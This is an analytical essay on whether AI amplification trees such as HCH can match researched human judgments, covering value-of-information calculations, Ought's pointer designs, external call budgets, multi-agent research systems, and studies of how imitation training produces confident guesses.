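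A policy here is a rule that takes data and returns behaviour. For example, a doctor's policy for patients with a certain fever might be to order a blood test, prescribe a drug if the test is positive, and send the patient home if it is negative. With some knowledge of the test and the drug, the doctor can work out all three parts before meeting a patient. The policy can be sound even though the doctor doesn't know a particular patient's result. If amplification only has to produce policies, it must close the reasoning gap for whatever evidence turns up, while whoever supplies the evidence is responsible for the information gap.

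Much then depends on whether the person at the centre of the tree is good enough to start with. Christiano said the real question was whether HCH reaches arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour as it grows. Answering it means asking whether a person who had never trained for a task would still be "universal", meaning, roughly, that enough consultation could make up for whatever they lacked at the start. His essay on considered judgment gives a four-year-old as a case where it couldn't. The child's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than their first reaction, and the child would also play terrible chess. An adult knows to ask "How should I approach this question?" and has time to use the reply. Christiano thought there was a good chance that this is enough. It probably is for chess, but nobody has shown that it is for science.

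The loop also makes the problem of short shifts worse, because each result gives the nodes more to take in. Another participant in the thread imagined a scientist who spends a week absorbing others' findings and has no time left to add anything. Christiano proposed in reply that the knowledge be spread over many people. If a theory is that reality satisfies two constraints, a different person can be responsible for each. He called it an open question whether this works.

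### What a check is worth

A tree that can answer "find out" needs some way to tell when that is the best answer. The statistician I. J. Good published a theorem in 1967 that helps. Write U(a) for the payoff of an action a, and e for the result of some check. A person who acts without checking can expect at best

V₀ = maxₐ E[U(a)]

and a person who checks first can expect

V₁ = E[maxₐ E[U(a) | e]]

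Good showed that V₁ is never less than V₀. Someone who has seen the result can still ignore it and take the action that looked best beforehand, which earns V₀ on average. Choosing the best action for each result can't do worse than that, and it does better if some possible result would make a different action preferable. The difference V₁ − V₀ is the *value of information*, the most that anyone should give up to get the result. The theorem assumes that the check is free, the person updates their probabilities correctly, and every action remains available afterwards.

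Suppose a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true. Acting on it gains 100 if it is true and loses 100 if it is false, while doing nothing gains and loses nothing. The expected value of acting at once is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. Now suppose a person can first check a source that is right 90 percent of the time. The probability that the claim is true and the source supports it is 0.54, and the probability that the claim is false and the source supports it is 0.04. A person who acts only when the source supports the claim can expect 54 − 4 = 50, so the check is worth up to 30. A source that was always right would be worth up to 40.

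The value depends heavily on where the person starts:

| Probability before the check | Best expected payoff without it | Expected payoff with it | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 96 | 96 | 0 |

When the claim's probability is 0.9 or higher, checking it has no value, because even a negative result would not make doing nothing the better choice. The person can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop checking. If the claim starts at 0.6 and the first source supports it, its probability rises above 0.9, and a second source of the same quality is worth nothing. If the first source contradicts the claim, a second is worth about 4.3. Someone who has to pay 5 per source should therefore consult only one before deciding.

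### More data than anyone could read

If every result goes into the question, the question may soon become too long for anyone to read. One could train a neural network on all the old cases and apply it to new ones, but the network may learn a rule that no sensible person would believe. Suppose every husky in a set of labelled photographs is standing on snow. A network could learn that white pixels at the bottom of a picture mean "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass.

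In 2020 Christiano proposed a method called "learning the prior", in which people decide what is plausible and machines do most of the reading. Let D be the old cases, each a question x with its known answer y. Let Z be a text of background claims, such as a description of each breed of dog. A computer searches for the Z that maximises

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over all the cases in D. Prior(Z) is the probability that people would give Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that they would give the correct answer in a single case if they assumed that Z was true. Models learn to imitate these human judgments, which lets the search cover billions of cases although no person thinks about more than one at a time. People then use the winning Z to answer a sample of the new questions, and a model learns from their answers to handle the rest.

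The descriptions "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "a husky is a picture with white at the bottom" fit the old photographs equally well. People find the first far more plausible, so it gets the higher score, and it also identifies huskies photographed on grass.

An unaided person can use a Z of a few pages, but with amplification Z could be as large as a library. A node identifying a dog would open only the entries it needed, while other nodes judged how plausible various parts of the library were. An amplified person could then draw on far more data than anyone could read. This search would only find data that already exist, so it would complement the experiments in the loop.

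### When the judgment itself is the product

The reply works for a machine that chooses actions, but not for a model that has to output what Jacobson would conclude about Romney's claim after researching it. The correct label for that claim is "False". A model that outputs "Ask the taxpayers' foundation for the totals" has given good advice but not the judgment. Distillation wouldn't correct this, because it trains the fast model to imitate the slow process, including any advice the slow process gives in place of a judgment.

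Christiano's argument about Mars is also weaker here. No definition can give a machine the result of an experiment that nobody has run, but the Massachusetts totals were already on file in 2012, and a researched judgment includes facts of that kind by definition.

Judging a claim can also take more research than deciding whether to act on it. When a claim starts at 0.98, the 90 percent source can't change the decision, but it still makes the reported probability slightly more accurate on average. When a claim starts at 0.6 and the first source supports it, the decision doesn't require a second source, though one would still improve the reported probability. A machine that researches only as far as its decisions require will often stop before it reaches the researched judgment.

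The best answer to this objection is to treat the report as an action whose value is its accuracy. Good's theorem then applies directly. At 0.6, the source is worth consulting if reducing expected squared error by about 0.15 justifies the resources required. The machine repeats the loop until no source within its resource limits would improve the report enough to justify consulting it. Developers then pair the original question with the last answer instead of the first. For Romney's claim, that answer would correctly be "False".

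This does give the right labels, but somebody has to do the research for every question in the training set, and the fast model was meant to avoid that work. For each new question, the trained model must either repeat the loop, which takes time, or guess the result. Treating the report as an action therefore makes the reply work only for systems that can keep doing research after training.

### Choosing research before doing any

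In the first round, the nodes have to choose what to investigate using only what they already know. Good's theorem doesn't help if their probabilities are bad, because it takes those probabilities as given. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.9 to a claim that their knowledge supports at only 0.6 will think the check is worthless, although it is worth 30. They will act without checking, expecting a payoff of 80 but getting 20 on average. Someone who wrongly believes that the source is right only half the time will also skip the check.

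Christiano accepted a version of this in an exchange with Alex Zhu, collected in Zhu's *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*. They were discussing whether an AI system would remain corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it. Christiano wrote that a system might fail to see that a decision was morally important and choose wrongly through "not realizing the VOI" (value of information). He considered this a different failure from resisting correction. That is a fair point about corrigibility, but the system would still have skipped research it needed.

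Much of the difficulty is a gap in reasoning, which closed trees are meant to fill. Nodes can work out that an estimate of 0.9 should have been 0.6, and the tree can assign one of them to list what would change the answer. Christiano expected people to ask their considered judgment this kind of question, including which experiments to explore and which considerations they had overlooked.

The first round of research can also be about how to do research. A tree can recommend asking a librarian which organizations track state spending, even if none of its nodes has heard of the taxpayers' foundation. Before 1877 nobody knew that Mars had moons, but a tree could have recommended looking for them. The tree can also start with research that uses few resources and does no lasting harm, and postpone the rest. In the exchange with Zhu, Christiano argued that it takes little sophistication to notice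 that an agreement binding all of one's future behaviour is a big deal, and that simple arguments about irreversibility and the use of resources cover most such cases.

I find no comparable remedy in these arguments for missing a check that no node proposes and that nothing in the evidence so far suggests. Human researchers miss such checks too, but a researcher in an archive may come across a document they weren't looking for, and a reporter on the telephone can follow up a surprising remark straight away. In the loop, a surprising finding has to be included in the report of the results, and the follow-up has to wait for another run of the tree. If the research plan covers only two budget totals, the report will probably contain nothing else. The objection is therefore strongest when the plan is narrow and each round is slow.

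### Rivals that already know

A rival may act while the machine is checking. Suppose the rival takes the whole gain in that time with probability q. Checking first is then worth 50(1 − q) and acting at once is still worth 20, so the machine should check if q is below 0.6 and act immediately if it is higher. Someone who already had the source's report could expect 50 without delay. A machine that follows the best policy can therefore still do worse than one that started with more information.

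Some of this disadvantage is avoidable. The machine can identify facts it may need later and gather them before they are urgent. It can also use whatever data its rival used. In his 2018 answer, Christiano assumed that people would give the policy access to all the empirical information it needed. In a later discussion of AI systems that make plans and others that supervise them, he likewise gave both the same data.

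But access to the data may not be enough if the rival is an AI model that has already learned from them. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagines a model that predicts what a person called Alice will say. The model may contain a detailed representation of her thoughts but be unable to answer the question "What is Alice thinking?" People could get at that knowledge only indirectly, for example by asking the model what she would say in various situations. A rival that used such a model to negotiate with Alice would still benefit from the representation. The nodes of a tree might have every conversation the model was trained on and still lack what the model had learned from them.

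Learning the prior is the best answer to this part of the objection. It would turn what a network learns from the data into a Z that people and trees can use. Christiano thought the method might be able to deal with inaccessible information, which he considered one of the largest conceptual obstacles left for amplification, but he said he was nowhere near a convincing argument that it would work. Searching for Z may be much harder than training a network directly, in which case the rival would still be ahead. He later wrote that a Z able to compete with a neural network might have to look much like the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. People can't read those directly, so turning them into something a node could use would itself be a large research problem.

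## Giving the tree access to documents, search, experiments and people

In the loop for weighing Mars, a machine collects the results and the tree runs again, so the nodes do no outside research themselves. The other way to give a tree outside information is to let its nodes look things up, take measurements and talk to people while they work.

Cotra once took this for granted when explaining HCH. A sceptic on a forum had asked why anyone expected HCH to give the benefits of one person thinking for a long time, and Cotra gave the example of buying a house. Hundreds of cities might be suitable, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of relevant features, such as safety, walkability and price per square foot. One person with enough time could check every neighbourhood in turn, while someone with an army of clones could send many to each neighbourhood, each to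 examine a single feature. One clone would combine the reports on a neighbourhood into an overall judgment, and others would compare neighbourhoods in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until only one was left.

Suppose there are 200 cities with 30 neighbourhoods each, and 30 features to examine in each neighbourhood. The 6,000 clones who combine reports and the 5,999 who compare neighbourhoods only have to think. The other 180,000, about 94 percent of the total, have to do fieldwork, although the example is offered as a picture of long thought. The sceptic concluded that the idea assumes problems "factor", meaning that they split into parts that different people can handle, and Cotra agreed. But the example also assumes that the clones can travel. In a closed tree, they could report only what Cotra already knew, and Cotra had never seen most of the places.

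Some of that fieldwork is easy to share among clones, since any number of them can read the same price list. But if thirty of them ring the same estate agent about the same street on the same morning, the agent may well raise the price.

### Sources that stay the same

Documents are the easiest thing to give a node, because a question can include a pointer to one. In Ought's version, a book can be a chain of pointers, each of which opens to a few sentences and a pointer to the rest of the book.

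Pointers also make research methods reusable. Ought suggests caching, which means storing every answer and reusing it whenever the same question comes up. If a node decided what to do without opening a pointer, its stored decision still applies when the pointer leads to a different document. A procedure for comparing two years of spending in Massachusetts would then also work for Ohio, and only the nodes that open the documents would need to do new work.

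Search is a little harder, because websites change. When the information changes slowly compared with the time the tree needs, Ought would still let nodes treat Google and Wikipedia as *functions*, rules that always return the same output for the same input. For example, a tree can safely treat Ohio's count of lost jobs as fixed if it finishes before statisticians revise the count.

Developers can keep nodes from contradicting each other by saving a copy of each page when a node first looks it up and giving that copy to every later node. The copy may be out of date, however. This hardly matters for checking a 2012 claim about spending in 2007, but for a forecast, an old copy could omit the one announcement that settles the question.

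### Sources that change when someone uses them

A conversation can't work this way, because each message changes the situation. The same is true of a running experiment or a computer that keeps its files and settings from one user to the next. Ought concludes that nodes can't all have direct access to such sources, because the nodes would interfere with each other.

Suppose a tree is investigating a car accident that had one witness. A node working on the damage asks the witness whether the left headlight was already broken before the crash. Later, a node working on visibility asks the witness which lights were on. The witness paid no attention to the headlights at the time, but the first question suggested that the left one was broken, so the witness says that only the right one was on. The second node reports this as an observation, which seems to be independent support for the first node's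 suspicion. Neither node can detect the contamination, because neither knows about the other's conversation.

This problem doesn't come up between nodes. Under one of Ought's schemes, a node can send a message to an agent called @1 and get back a reply along with @2, the same agent after that exchange. Unlike someone questioning a witness, the node can then ask @1 a different question as if the first exchange had never happened.

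Ought's first idea for such cases is a *resource pointer*, which nodes can use but not copy. With the witness it would work like this:

1. One node holds &1, the pointer to the witness in their present state.
2. The node asks a question. This uses up &1, and the reply comes with a new pointer, &2.
3. If the node wants someone else to continue, it passes &2 to a subnode and loses its own access.
4. When the subnode has finished, it hands back the latest pointer with its answer.

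With a resource pointer, only one node can talk to the witness at a time, so all the questions form a single sequence. Resource pointers would also deal with an oddity in Christiano's notion of considered judgment, where two calls could each use up the last of the same blood sample. The node that runs the test would use up the sample's pointer, so no other node could use the sample again.

A resource pointer doesn't undo the effect of a leading question, however. Whoever takes over at &7 needs to know what the witness has already heard, so the pointer should come with a transcript. Planning the interview in advance would be better still. Thirty nodes could submit their questions to one node, which would remove duplicates and put open questions such as "What did you see?" before those that suggest an answer. A single node would then conduct the interview, much as one person would in an ordinary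 investigation.

The remaining problem is that external calls take time, while Ought's abstract schemes assume that a subnode replies instantly. Without that assumption, the top node's working time would limit the whole tree. A laboratory may need two days to grow bacteria from a blood sample, however many nodes are waiting. For trees of real people, Ought prefers to stop the clock while a node waits and let a different worker continue afterwards from the notes. This loses the original worker's unwritten impressions, which may matter more after an interview than after a multiplication problem.

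### A billion nodes and one telephone

In the comments on *Humans Consulting HCH*, a reader asked what a tree could do if it had ten levels, and each person in it had one day and ten questions to ask the level below. Christiano guessed that it might get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least if the nodes could use pointers. He added that this was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree has

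1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ = 1,111,111,111

nodes, and they do about three million years of work between them.

If one node in a thousand makes a single external call, the tree makes more than 1.1 million calls. A search engine can easily handle that many, but people can't. If each call were a twenty-minute telephone interview, the calls would take up about 370,000 hours of other people's time, or 185 years of full-time work. If one call in ten thousand went to the taxpayers' foundation in Massachusetts, its research director would have to answer 111 of them.

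Many of those calls would be repeats. A commenter on the same page pointed out that nodes mostly communicate up and down the tree, so thousands of branches might each prove the same lemma, a small result used in a larger proof. They might also each ask the foundation for the same budget total. If the branches shared a store of answers, the foundation would need to provide that total only once.

The remaining calls need rationing. Ought gives each node's workspace a budget, counted in calls to human workers. A node that asks a subquestion decides how much of its own budget the subnode may spend, and gets back whatever is left over. Developers could ration external calls the same way, but dividing them equally would work badly, because they would run out before reaching the nodes near the bottom, which have the concrete questions, such as what the state spent in 2007. Suppose the top node has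 100 calls and passes ten to each of its ten subnodes, and each of those passes one to each of its own ten. The 100 nodes on the third level then have one call each, with none left for the billion or so nodes below them.

It would be better to let nodes near the bottom send requests upward, and to make a call only when a node above can use the answer. Two of Ought's suggestions fit this well. One is to give a branch a small budget at first and increase it later. The other is "lazy" evaluation, which puts off a subquestion until another step needs the result. In Romney's case, nodes could determine whether "cut" refers to raw dollars before anyone looks for inflation figures. If there are too few calls to meet every request, the tree would still have to estimate which requests matter most. Value of information is the right measure for this, as long as the nodes' probabilities are reasonable.

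### When one finding leads to the next

A researcher might start with a known record in an archive of 1,000, where each record names the next one to read, and want the tenth in the chain. Ten lookups are enough, but they have to happen one after another, because each record must be read to find the next. Alternatively, the tree could send out 1,000 nodes to read the whole archive in a single round, then follow the chain afterwards.

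Compromises save surprisingly little time for the number of extra lookups they require, unless there are enough nodes to read nearly everything. Suppose that in each round, one node reads the next record in the chain and 99 others read unread records at random, in case some are useful later. Reaching the tenth record then takes six or seven rounds on average, which means 600 or 700 lookups.

Reading everything may be fine for a public archive, but with medical files it means reading about 990 patients' histories needlessly. Similarly, a doctor wouldn't order every available test at once, because some tests do harm and the first result would make most of the others pointless.

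How much the order matters also depends on where the external calls happen. A node that can search for itself may follow all ten links within its own fifteen minutes. If new information reaches the tree only between runs, the same chain takes ten runs. *Capability amplification* defines an amplified system in terms of such a sequence. The system receives an observation o[1], produces an action a[1], then receives o[2], and so on until a time limit, for instance one day, after which it no longer responds to what it observes. Christiano therefore counts handling longer sequences as one way for a system to be better. If each run takes an hour, a tree can respond to 24 observations in a day, which is enough for a chain of ten records but not 100.

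Ought describes how to reduce the work in repeated runs. The top question contains a pointer to all the observations so far, so in a naive implementation each new observation means repeating the work of all 1.1 billion nodes. Ought instead keeps the workspaces from the last run, records which observations each one used, marks the affected ones as *stale*, and redoes only those. If a corrected figure matters to one node on the bottom level, only that node and the nine above it have to be redone.

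Reusing earlier work saves effort only when the new finding leaves the questions unchanged. A corrected total for 2007 changes a subtraction and perhaps a verdict. But if someone found a recording in which Romney explained that he had meant the number of state employees, nearly every subquestion about budgets would become irrelevant, and the tree would need new branches about employment that couldn't reuse any of the old work. Findings like this matter most, and the tree can be revised only after a node recognises one.

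### Noticing what nobody asked about

Suppose a node has the question "What did Massachusetts spend in fiscal 2007?" It opens a table, finds the total, and sees a footnote saying that the state moved a large programme to a separate account in 2005. (Jacobson's article mentions no such footnote in the real case.) The footnote would matter a lot to anyone comparing 2007 with 2002, but the node has only the question about 2007. It returns the total without the footnote, which is a correct answer to that question.

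The obvious remedy is to include the purpose in the question: "We want to know whether spending fell between 2002 and 2007." A competent person would then mention the footnote. It also helps to include the answer that the node above expects. If that is roughly $26 billion and the table shows $40 billion, the node reading the table can see that something needs explaining. Most subquestions don't include an expected answer to compare a finding against.

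Extra context takes up part of each node's fifteen minutes, and a node that knows which answer its parent expects may stop looking once it finds that answer. Still, a sentence explaining a question's purpose does little harm compared with a missed footnote. It also fits Ought's general instruction to its nodes to return whatever is most helpful to the agent that asked, so an answer can include a remark that nobody requested.

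Then the remark has to reach someone who can act on it. If it is found at the bottom of a tree of ten levels, nine nodes, including the finder, must each choose to include it for it to reach the top. If each does so with a probability of 0.9, the remark arrives only 39 percent of the time. If it matters to a different branch, it must first go up to a node above both branches and then back down in a subquestion.

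Follow-up questions are of limited help. A node can ask a subnode "Did anything in the table surprise you?", but with real workers, Ought would have a different person answer. That person would see only what the first worker wrote down, so anything the first worker noticed but didn't record would be lost. It would be safer to have every node include any surprises in its original answer, even if most had none to report.

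Ought also proposes *reflection*, a command that turns the tree into data that a node can inspect. If this covers the nodes above, a worker who finds the footnote can check them to see why somebody wanted the total. In Ought's example, a node checks which unit of measurement would be most useful. Reflection is meant to catch failures in which every node acts sensibly given what it sees but the overall result is still wrong. Ought admits that this is circular, because understanding a huge tree requires nodes that each see a small part of it to combine what they know, which is the ability in doubt.

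If every node could write in and search a shared notebook, findings wouldn't have to be passed up the tree. Ought is wary of letting one node alter things that distant nodes depend on, because this makes it less clear what each node should be trying to do. A notebook that nodes can add to but not edit would avoid much of this problem, but it would grow very long, and someone would have to choose what to read.

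A large tree has an advantage over a single researcher because it can compare every pair of findings. Two findings can be unremarkable separately but startling together. For example, one node might find that a hospital enrolled 200 patients in a drug trial in March, while another finds that the hospital's only suitable ward was closed that month. No amount of context would give either node reason to doubt its own finding. But 1,000 recorded findings form only 499,500 pairs, and a tree can assign each pair to a separate node to check whether the two fit together. That would take less than 0.05% of the nodes in the ten-level tree. The tree could also check all of the roughly 166 million sets of three. A good human researcher couldn't make all those comparisons, but would probably think of the important ones first.

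Most of the difficulty lies in getting a finding written down. Once someone has done that, a narrow view is a smaller obstacle. One scheme in *Capability amplification* gives every observation some attention by passing observations to a "leader" one at a time and creating a new agent to think about each. This works for observations that somebody has already separated out, such as a test result, but a reader must first decide that a footnote counts as an observation.

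### How current research systems divide the work

AI companies now sell trees of this kind, with language models as the nodes. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one. A lead agent, an instance of the company's model Claude, reads the user's question and makes a plan. It stores the plan in a separate memory, because the system discards text once the lead agent's working context exceeds 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It then starts several subagents, usually three to five, which search the web and the user's own files in parallel. Each subagent reads its results, looks for gaps and chooses its next search accordingly. After the subagents report, the lead agent either sends out more or finishes the report. Another agent then links the report's claims to sources.

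Subagents turned out to need much more detailed instructions than they first received. Early lead agents gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, one subagent investigated the 2021 car chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The lead agent now gives each subagent an objective, an answer format, guidance on which tools and sources to use, and the limits of its task.

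Anthropic also had to write rules about effort, because agents misjudged how much a query needed. Some had started 50 subagents for a simple query or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. The rules allow one agent and three to ten tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research. These rules are cruder than calculating the value of each call, but they don't require reliable probabilities.

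The design works best when the parts of a question don't depend on each other. One of Anthropic's examples is naming the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, where a subagent can look up one company's board without knowing another's. Anthropic considers tasks with many dependencies between agents a poor fit, as the chain of records would suggest. Dependencies between steps matter less within a single branch, because one subagent can follow a chain of links by itself.

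The 2025 version handled unexpected findings less well. The lead agent waited for a whole group of subagents to finish before doing anything else, so it couldn't redirect them, and one slow search could hold up the entire system. The subagents couldn't coordinate either, so if one discovered in its first minute that the question was based on a mistake, the others carried on. But because the tree had only two levels, the subagent reported its discovery directly to the lead agent, which could change its plan in the next round.

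For longer results, Anthropic recommends that subagents save their work in files and send the lead agent only a short reference, because findings lose information each time an agent retells them. Like Ought's pointers, these references let the lead agent pass a table of figures to another agent without copying or even reading it.

Later systems share more between agents. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes a 2026 platform on which a coordinator runs up to 20 different agents in up to 25 simultaneous threads. Each agent has its own context and tools, but they all use one file system. A separate process, "dreaming", reads the stored memory and up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, better organised memory without duplicates or outdated entries. The old memory stays intact, so the process can't destroy a note whose importance only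 becomes clear later.

Agents can now also talk to each other. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes teams in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code whose members work in parallel and coordinate as they go, which the subagents of 2025 could not do. Such conversation needs limits, because Anthropic had found that its early agents distracted each other with too many updates, and the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 45 with 10 agents to 3,160 with 80.

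Future of Being Human's *A quick update on using Claude Fable 5 for research* describes a project with about that many agents, in which a user asked the model for a rigorously researched paper on AI and higher education. By the model's count, the project involved more than 80 agents, 2,000 tool uses and over 120 primary sources, and took nearly 15 hours. The user left the method entirely to the model, and almost half of the tokens still went to verification. The agents formed tentative hypotheses, tested them and changed them, so the plan did respond to what they found.

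This tree is very different from the one in Christiano's discussion. Its agents averaged about 25 tool uses each. Some of these only handled files, but if even a tenth reached outside sources, each agent made 2.5 external calls on average, which is 2,500 times the rate of one per thousand nodes. Real research systems have few nodes, and those nodes spend much of their time looking things up.

Much larger groups of agents exist for a different kind of work. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents spent eight days building a prototype operating system, and that 1,000 agents took 30 hours to put an existing proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. Agents on such projects can run their code or submit a proof to a checker as often as they like, without taking up anyone's time or changing what they are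 testing. They are mostly closing what this report calls reasoning gaps, and a tree can grow very large when it doesn't need outside people to answer its questions.

### The least access each judgment needs

Anthropic remarks that an agent searching the web for information that exists only in Slack, an office messaging service, has no chance of finding it. Adding more agents wouldn't help. To match a researched judgment, a tree needs access to the sources that the judgment depends on, which vary considerably with the kind of judgment.

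Reviewing a scientific paper requires the least outside access. A closed tree given the paper can check the arithmetic and assess whether the conclusions follow from the results. It also needs the earlier literature to judge reliably whether the results are new. Reviewers don't usually repeat the experiments, so a tree that only has to match their judgment needn't either.

A fact-check like Jacobson's needs the relevant records. Search is enough if they are public, but if they are in an organisation's files, some node must be able to request them. The fact-check doesn't require a conversation with the foundation's research director, who only confirmed a reading of "cut" that nodes could reach by thinking.

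Forecasting depends more on recent information than on any particular document, because no source contains the outcome yet. A tree with perfect access to last month's news may forecast less accurately than a person who has read this morning's. The tree should therefore record the date of everything it reads and redo the affected parts of its work when something changes.

Diagnosis usually can't rely on documents alone, because the deciding facts have to come from the patient. Somebody has to ask about symptoms and order tests, and each result affects which test makes sense next. The nodes can't all do this separately, because the patient will tire of answering the same question and can give only so much blood. Once a result exists, though, other nodes can study it in parallel.

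Hiring relies on both documents and people. Any number of nodes can read an application or mark a sample of the candidate's work, but an interview changes the candidate, who learns from the early questions what the employer wants to hear. A dozen separate calls to a former colleague would also produce a worse reference than a single good conversation.

These are minimums for typical cases. A patient whose records already settle the diagnosis needs no new test, and a claim about a secret programme may need far more than a search.

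| Researched judgment | Least access it usually needs | How the nodes can share that access |
|---|---|---|
| Paper review | The full paper and the earlier literature | Saved copies for every node |
| Fact-check | Search, and a way to request records that aren't public | Saved copies for every node; one request per record |
| Forecast | Dated news up to the moment of the forecast | Saved copies, with a partial re-run when news arrives |
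| Diagnosis | A conversation with the patient, and tests in sequence | One node at a time with the patient; results open to all |
| Hiring | The application, a work sample, an interview and a reference | Copies of the papers; one interviewer at a time for each person |

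## Training a model to predict the results of research

People cannot do outside research, such as interviewing witnesses or ordering blood tests, for every question a machine has to answer, so in practice a trained model replaces most of the tree of subquestions and people do the full work on only a small share of the questions. In Christiano's sketch of a machine that consults considered judgment, people answer 1 percent of the questions, and an algorithm predicts the other 99 percent of answers from the log. A person who answers a question spends a few days on it and asks the machine subquestions along the way. If the predictions are perfect, the machine's answers are the person's considered judgment.

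Christiano's first version drew the practice questions at random. Nearly all random strings are gibberish, so an algorithm could be right about 99.999 percent of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. In the revised version, the algorithm also predicts which questions will come up during the work, and people practise on those. A 0 or a 1 in the log indicates whether an answer or a question comes next.

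The 1 percent chance that each subquestion brings in a person also has to shrink as trees get wider. If each person asks 50 subquestions, the expected number of sessions doubles. At 100 subquestions each, it is infinite.

A more serious problem is that the log contains only questions and answers. If a person spends those few days in an archive, the answer goes into the log but the documents don't. When a similar question comes in, the algorithm has to predict the contents of an archive it has never seen. Christiano notes in *Humans Consulting HCH* that a tree built from a predictor's guesses about what people would say can't be more capable than the predictor. A tree built from a predictor without access to the findings would therefore lack access to them too.

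### Guessing what somebody found

Suppose research will move a person to a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05, with equal chance, and nothing in the question indicates which. If a model predicts 0.5, the average of the two, it is always off by 0.45, for a squared error of 0.2025. If it instead picks one of the two at random, it is exactly right half the time and off by 0.9 the other half, for an expected squared error of 0.405.

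| What the model outputs | Expected squared error against the person's label | Expected squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 0.05, picked at random | 0.405 | 0.4525 |
| The average, 0.5 | 0.2025 | 0.25 |
| The correct label, after seeing the findings | 0 | 0.0475 |

(The last column assumes that the person's probabilities are accurate, so that claims labelled 0.95 are true 95 percent of the time.)

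Whether a model outputs the average or a sample depends on how it is trained. A model trained to minimise squared error will output the average. A language model learns how often each answer occurs and usually picks one in proportion, and Christiano's algorithm also outputs a sample. Sampling always doubles the expected squared error, but the bigger problem is that a sampled answer of 0.95 looks like the result of research, while a reader can see that an average of 0.5 means the model can't tell.

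A closed tree can remove the false confidence by asking the model many times and averaging the answers. With n independent samples, the expected error is 0.2025 × (1 + 1/n), or about 0.223 for ten samples. It never falls below 0.2025, because all the samples come from a model that hasn't seen the findings.

Adding many fast labels doesn't help either. Evans and colleagues found that people often answered 50 percent when judging quickly, then moved confidently in one direction or the other when they had more time. If fast judges lack the evidence, they answer 50 percent whether the researched label will be 95 percent or 5 percent, so even a million of their labels would not help a model distinguish the two cases.

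Some of the change in judgments that Evans and colleagues saw must have come from thinking alone, since it also appeared in the task where nobody could look anything up. Fast labels may be more useful in that task, because the model and the judge have the same evidence. They can also help if some of the people giving them already know the answer. A former Massachusetts budget official might call Romney's claim false at once, and that label would contain evidence that other people's labels lack.

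### Imitating someone who knows more

A model that works in several steps can also treat its own guesses as findings. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this using two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from recordings of many such games, but the recordings leave out what the expert knew.

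The model does well as a spectator. When the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. But if the model has to play, it can only choose a box at random. Suppose it chooses box 1. In every recorded game, the opened box contained the prize, so the model now predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is one half. In symbols, where a is the choice of box,

P(prize | a) = 1, but P(prize | do(a)) = 1/2

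The expression do(a) means that somebody made the choice without knowing what the expert knew. An expert's choice is evidence about where the prize is, but the model's own choice isn't.

The mistake can mislead a model even when it sees the results of its actions. Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which paid out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. Their expert played the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. When an expert picks a machine, the odds that it is the best one, compared with any other given machine, go up sixfold. When a machine doesn't pay out, those odds fall to a third of what they were. So a model that counts its own random pick as an expert's will double its odds on that machine after a losing play. Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 rounds in which the model made this mistake, and in two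 of them it settled on a wrong machine. In three runs where it learned only from the payouts, it found the best machine every time.

The same thing can happen when a model writes a fact-check. In the articles it was trained on, a sentence like "Spending rose 24 percent" usually came from someone who had checked the figure. If the model writes that sentence without checking, it will continue with whatever normally follows, including a confident verdict. In a tree, the node above then receives the verdict as an answer, with no sign that it began as a guess.

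The guess can even get into Christiano's log. A person working through one of the 1 percent of cases might ask the machine what a state spent and base a judgment on its guess. The log would then record that judgment as researched. Ortega and colleagues similarly warn that retraining a language model on text it wrote earlier can only confirm its errors.

More recordings wouldn't solve the problem, even if they contained every possible sequence of moves, because they still wouldn't show what the expert knew in each game. Ortega and colleagues propose having the expert watch the model play and reveal, after each choice, what the expert would have done. The model then learns to stay uncertain until it observes a result. The expert must be available and know the hidden fact, and Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Their remedy removes the model's false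 confidence, but its first choice of box is still a coin toss.

They add that the problem becomes negligible if the model's observations reveal enough about the hidden fact. Suppose the expert had learned the prize's location from a note. If the recordings included the note, and the model could read a new one before each game, imitation would work.

### Where confident guesses come from

A language model *hallucinates* when it states a plausible falsehood. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that training a model on answers it has no basis for can cause this. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small language model, further on multiple-choice questions. In the training data, the correct answer to questions outside the model's existing knowledge was B half the time and C the other half. The less familiar a new question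 was, the closer the model came to answering B half the time and C half the time, whatever the right answer. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess".

Distillation from researched judgments would produce many training examples of this kind, because the answers depend on findings the model was never given. If 70 percent of the researched claims were false, the best blind guess about an unfamiliar claim would be "False" 70 percent of the time.

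In a test with trivia questions, Kang and colleagues changed the model's guess by relabelling the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know". The model then gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. When they assigned the same number of these labels at random, the model gave that answer as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. A developer could therefore train a model to admit that it lacks the findings, but the model would still not supply a researched judgment.

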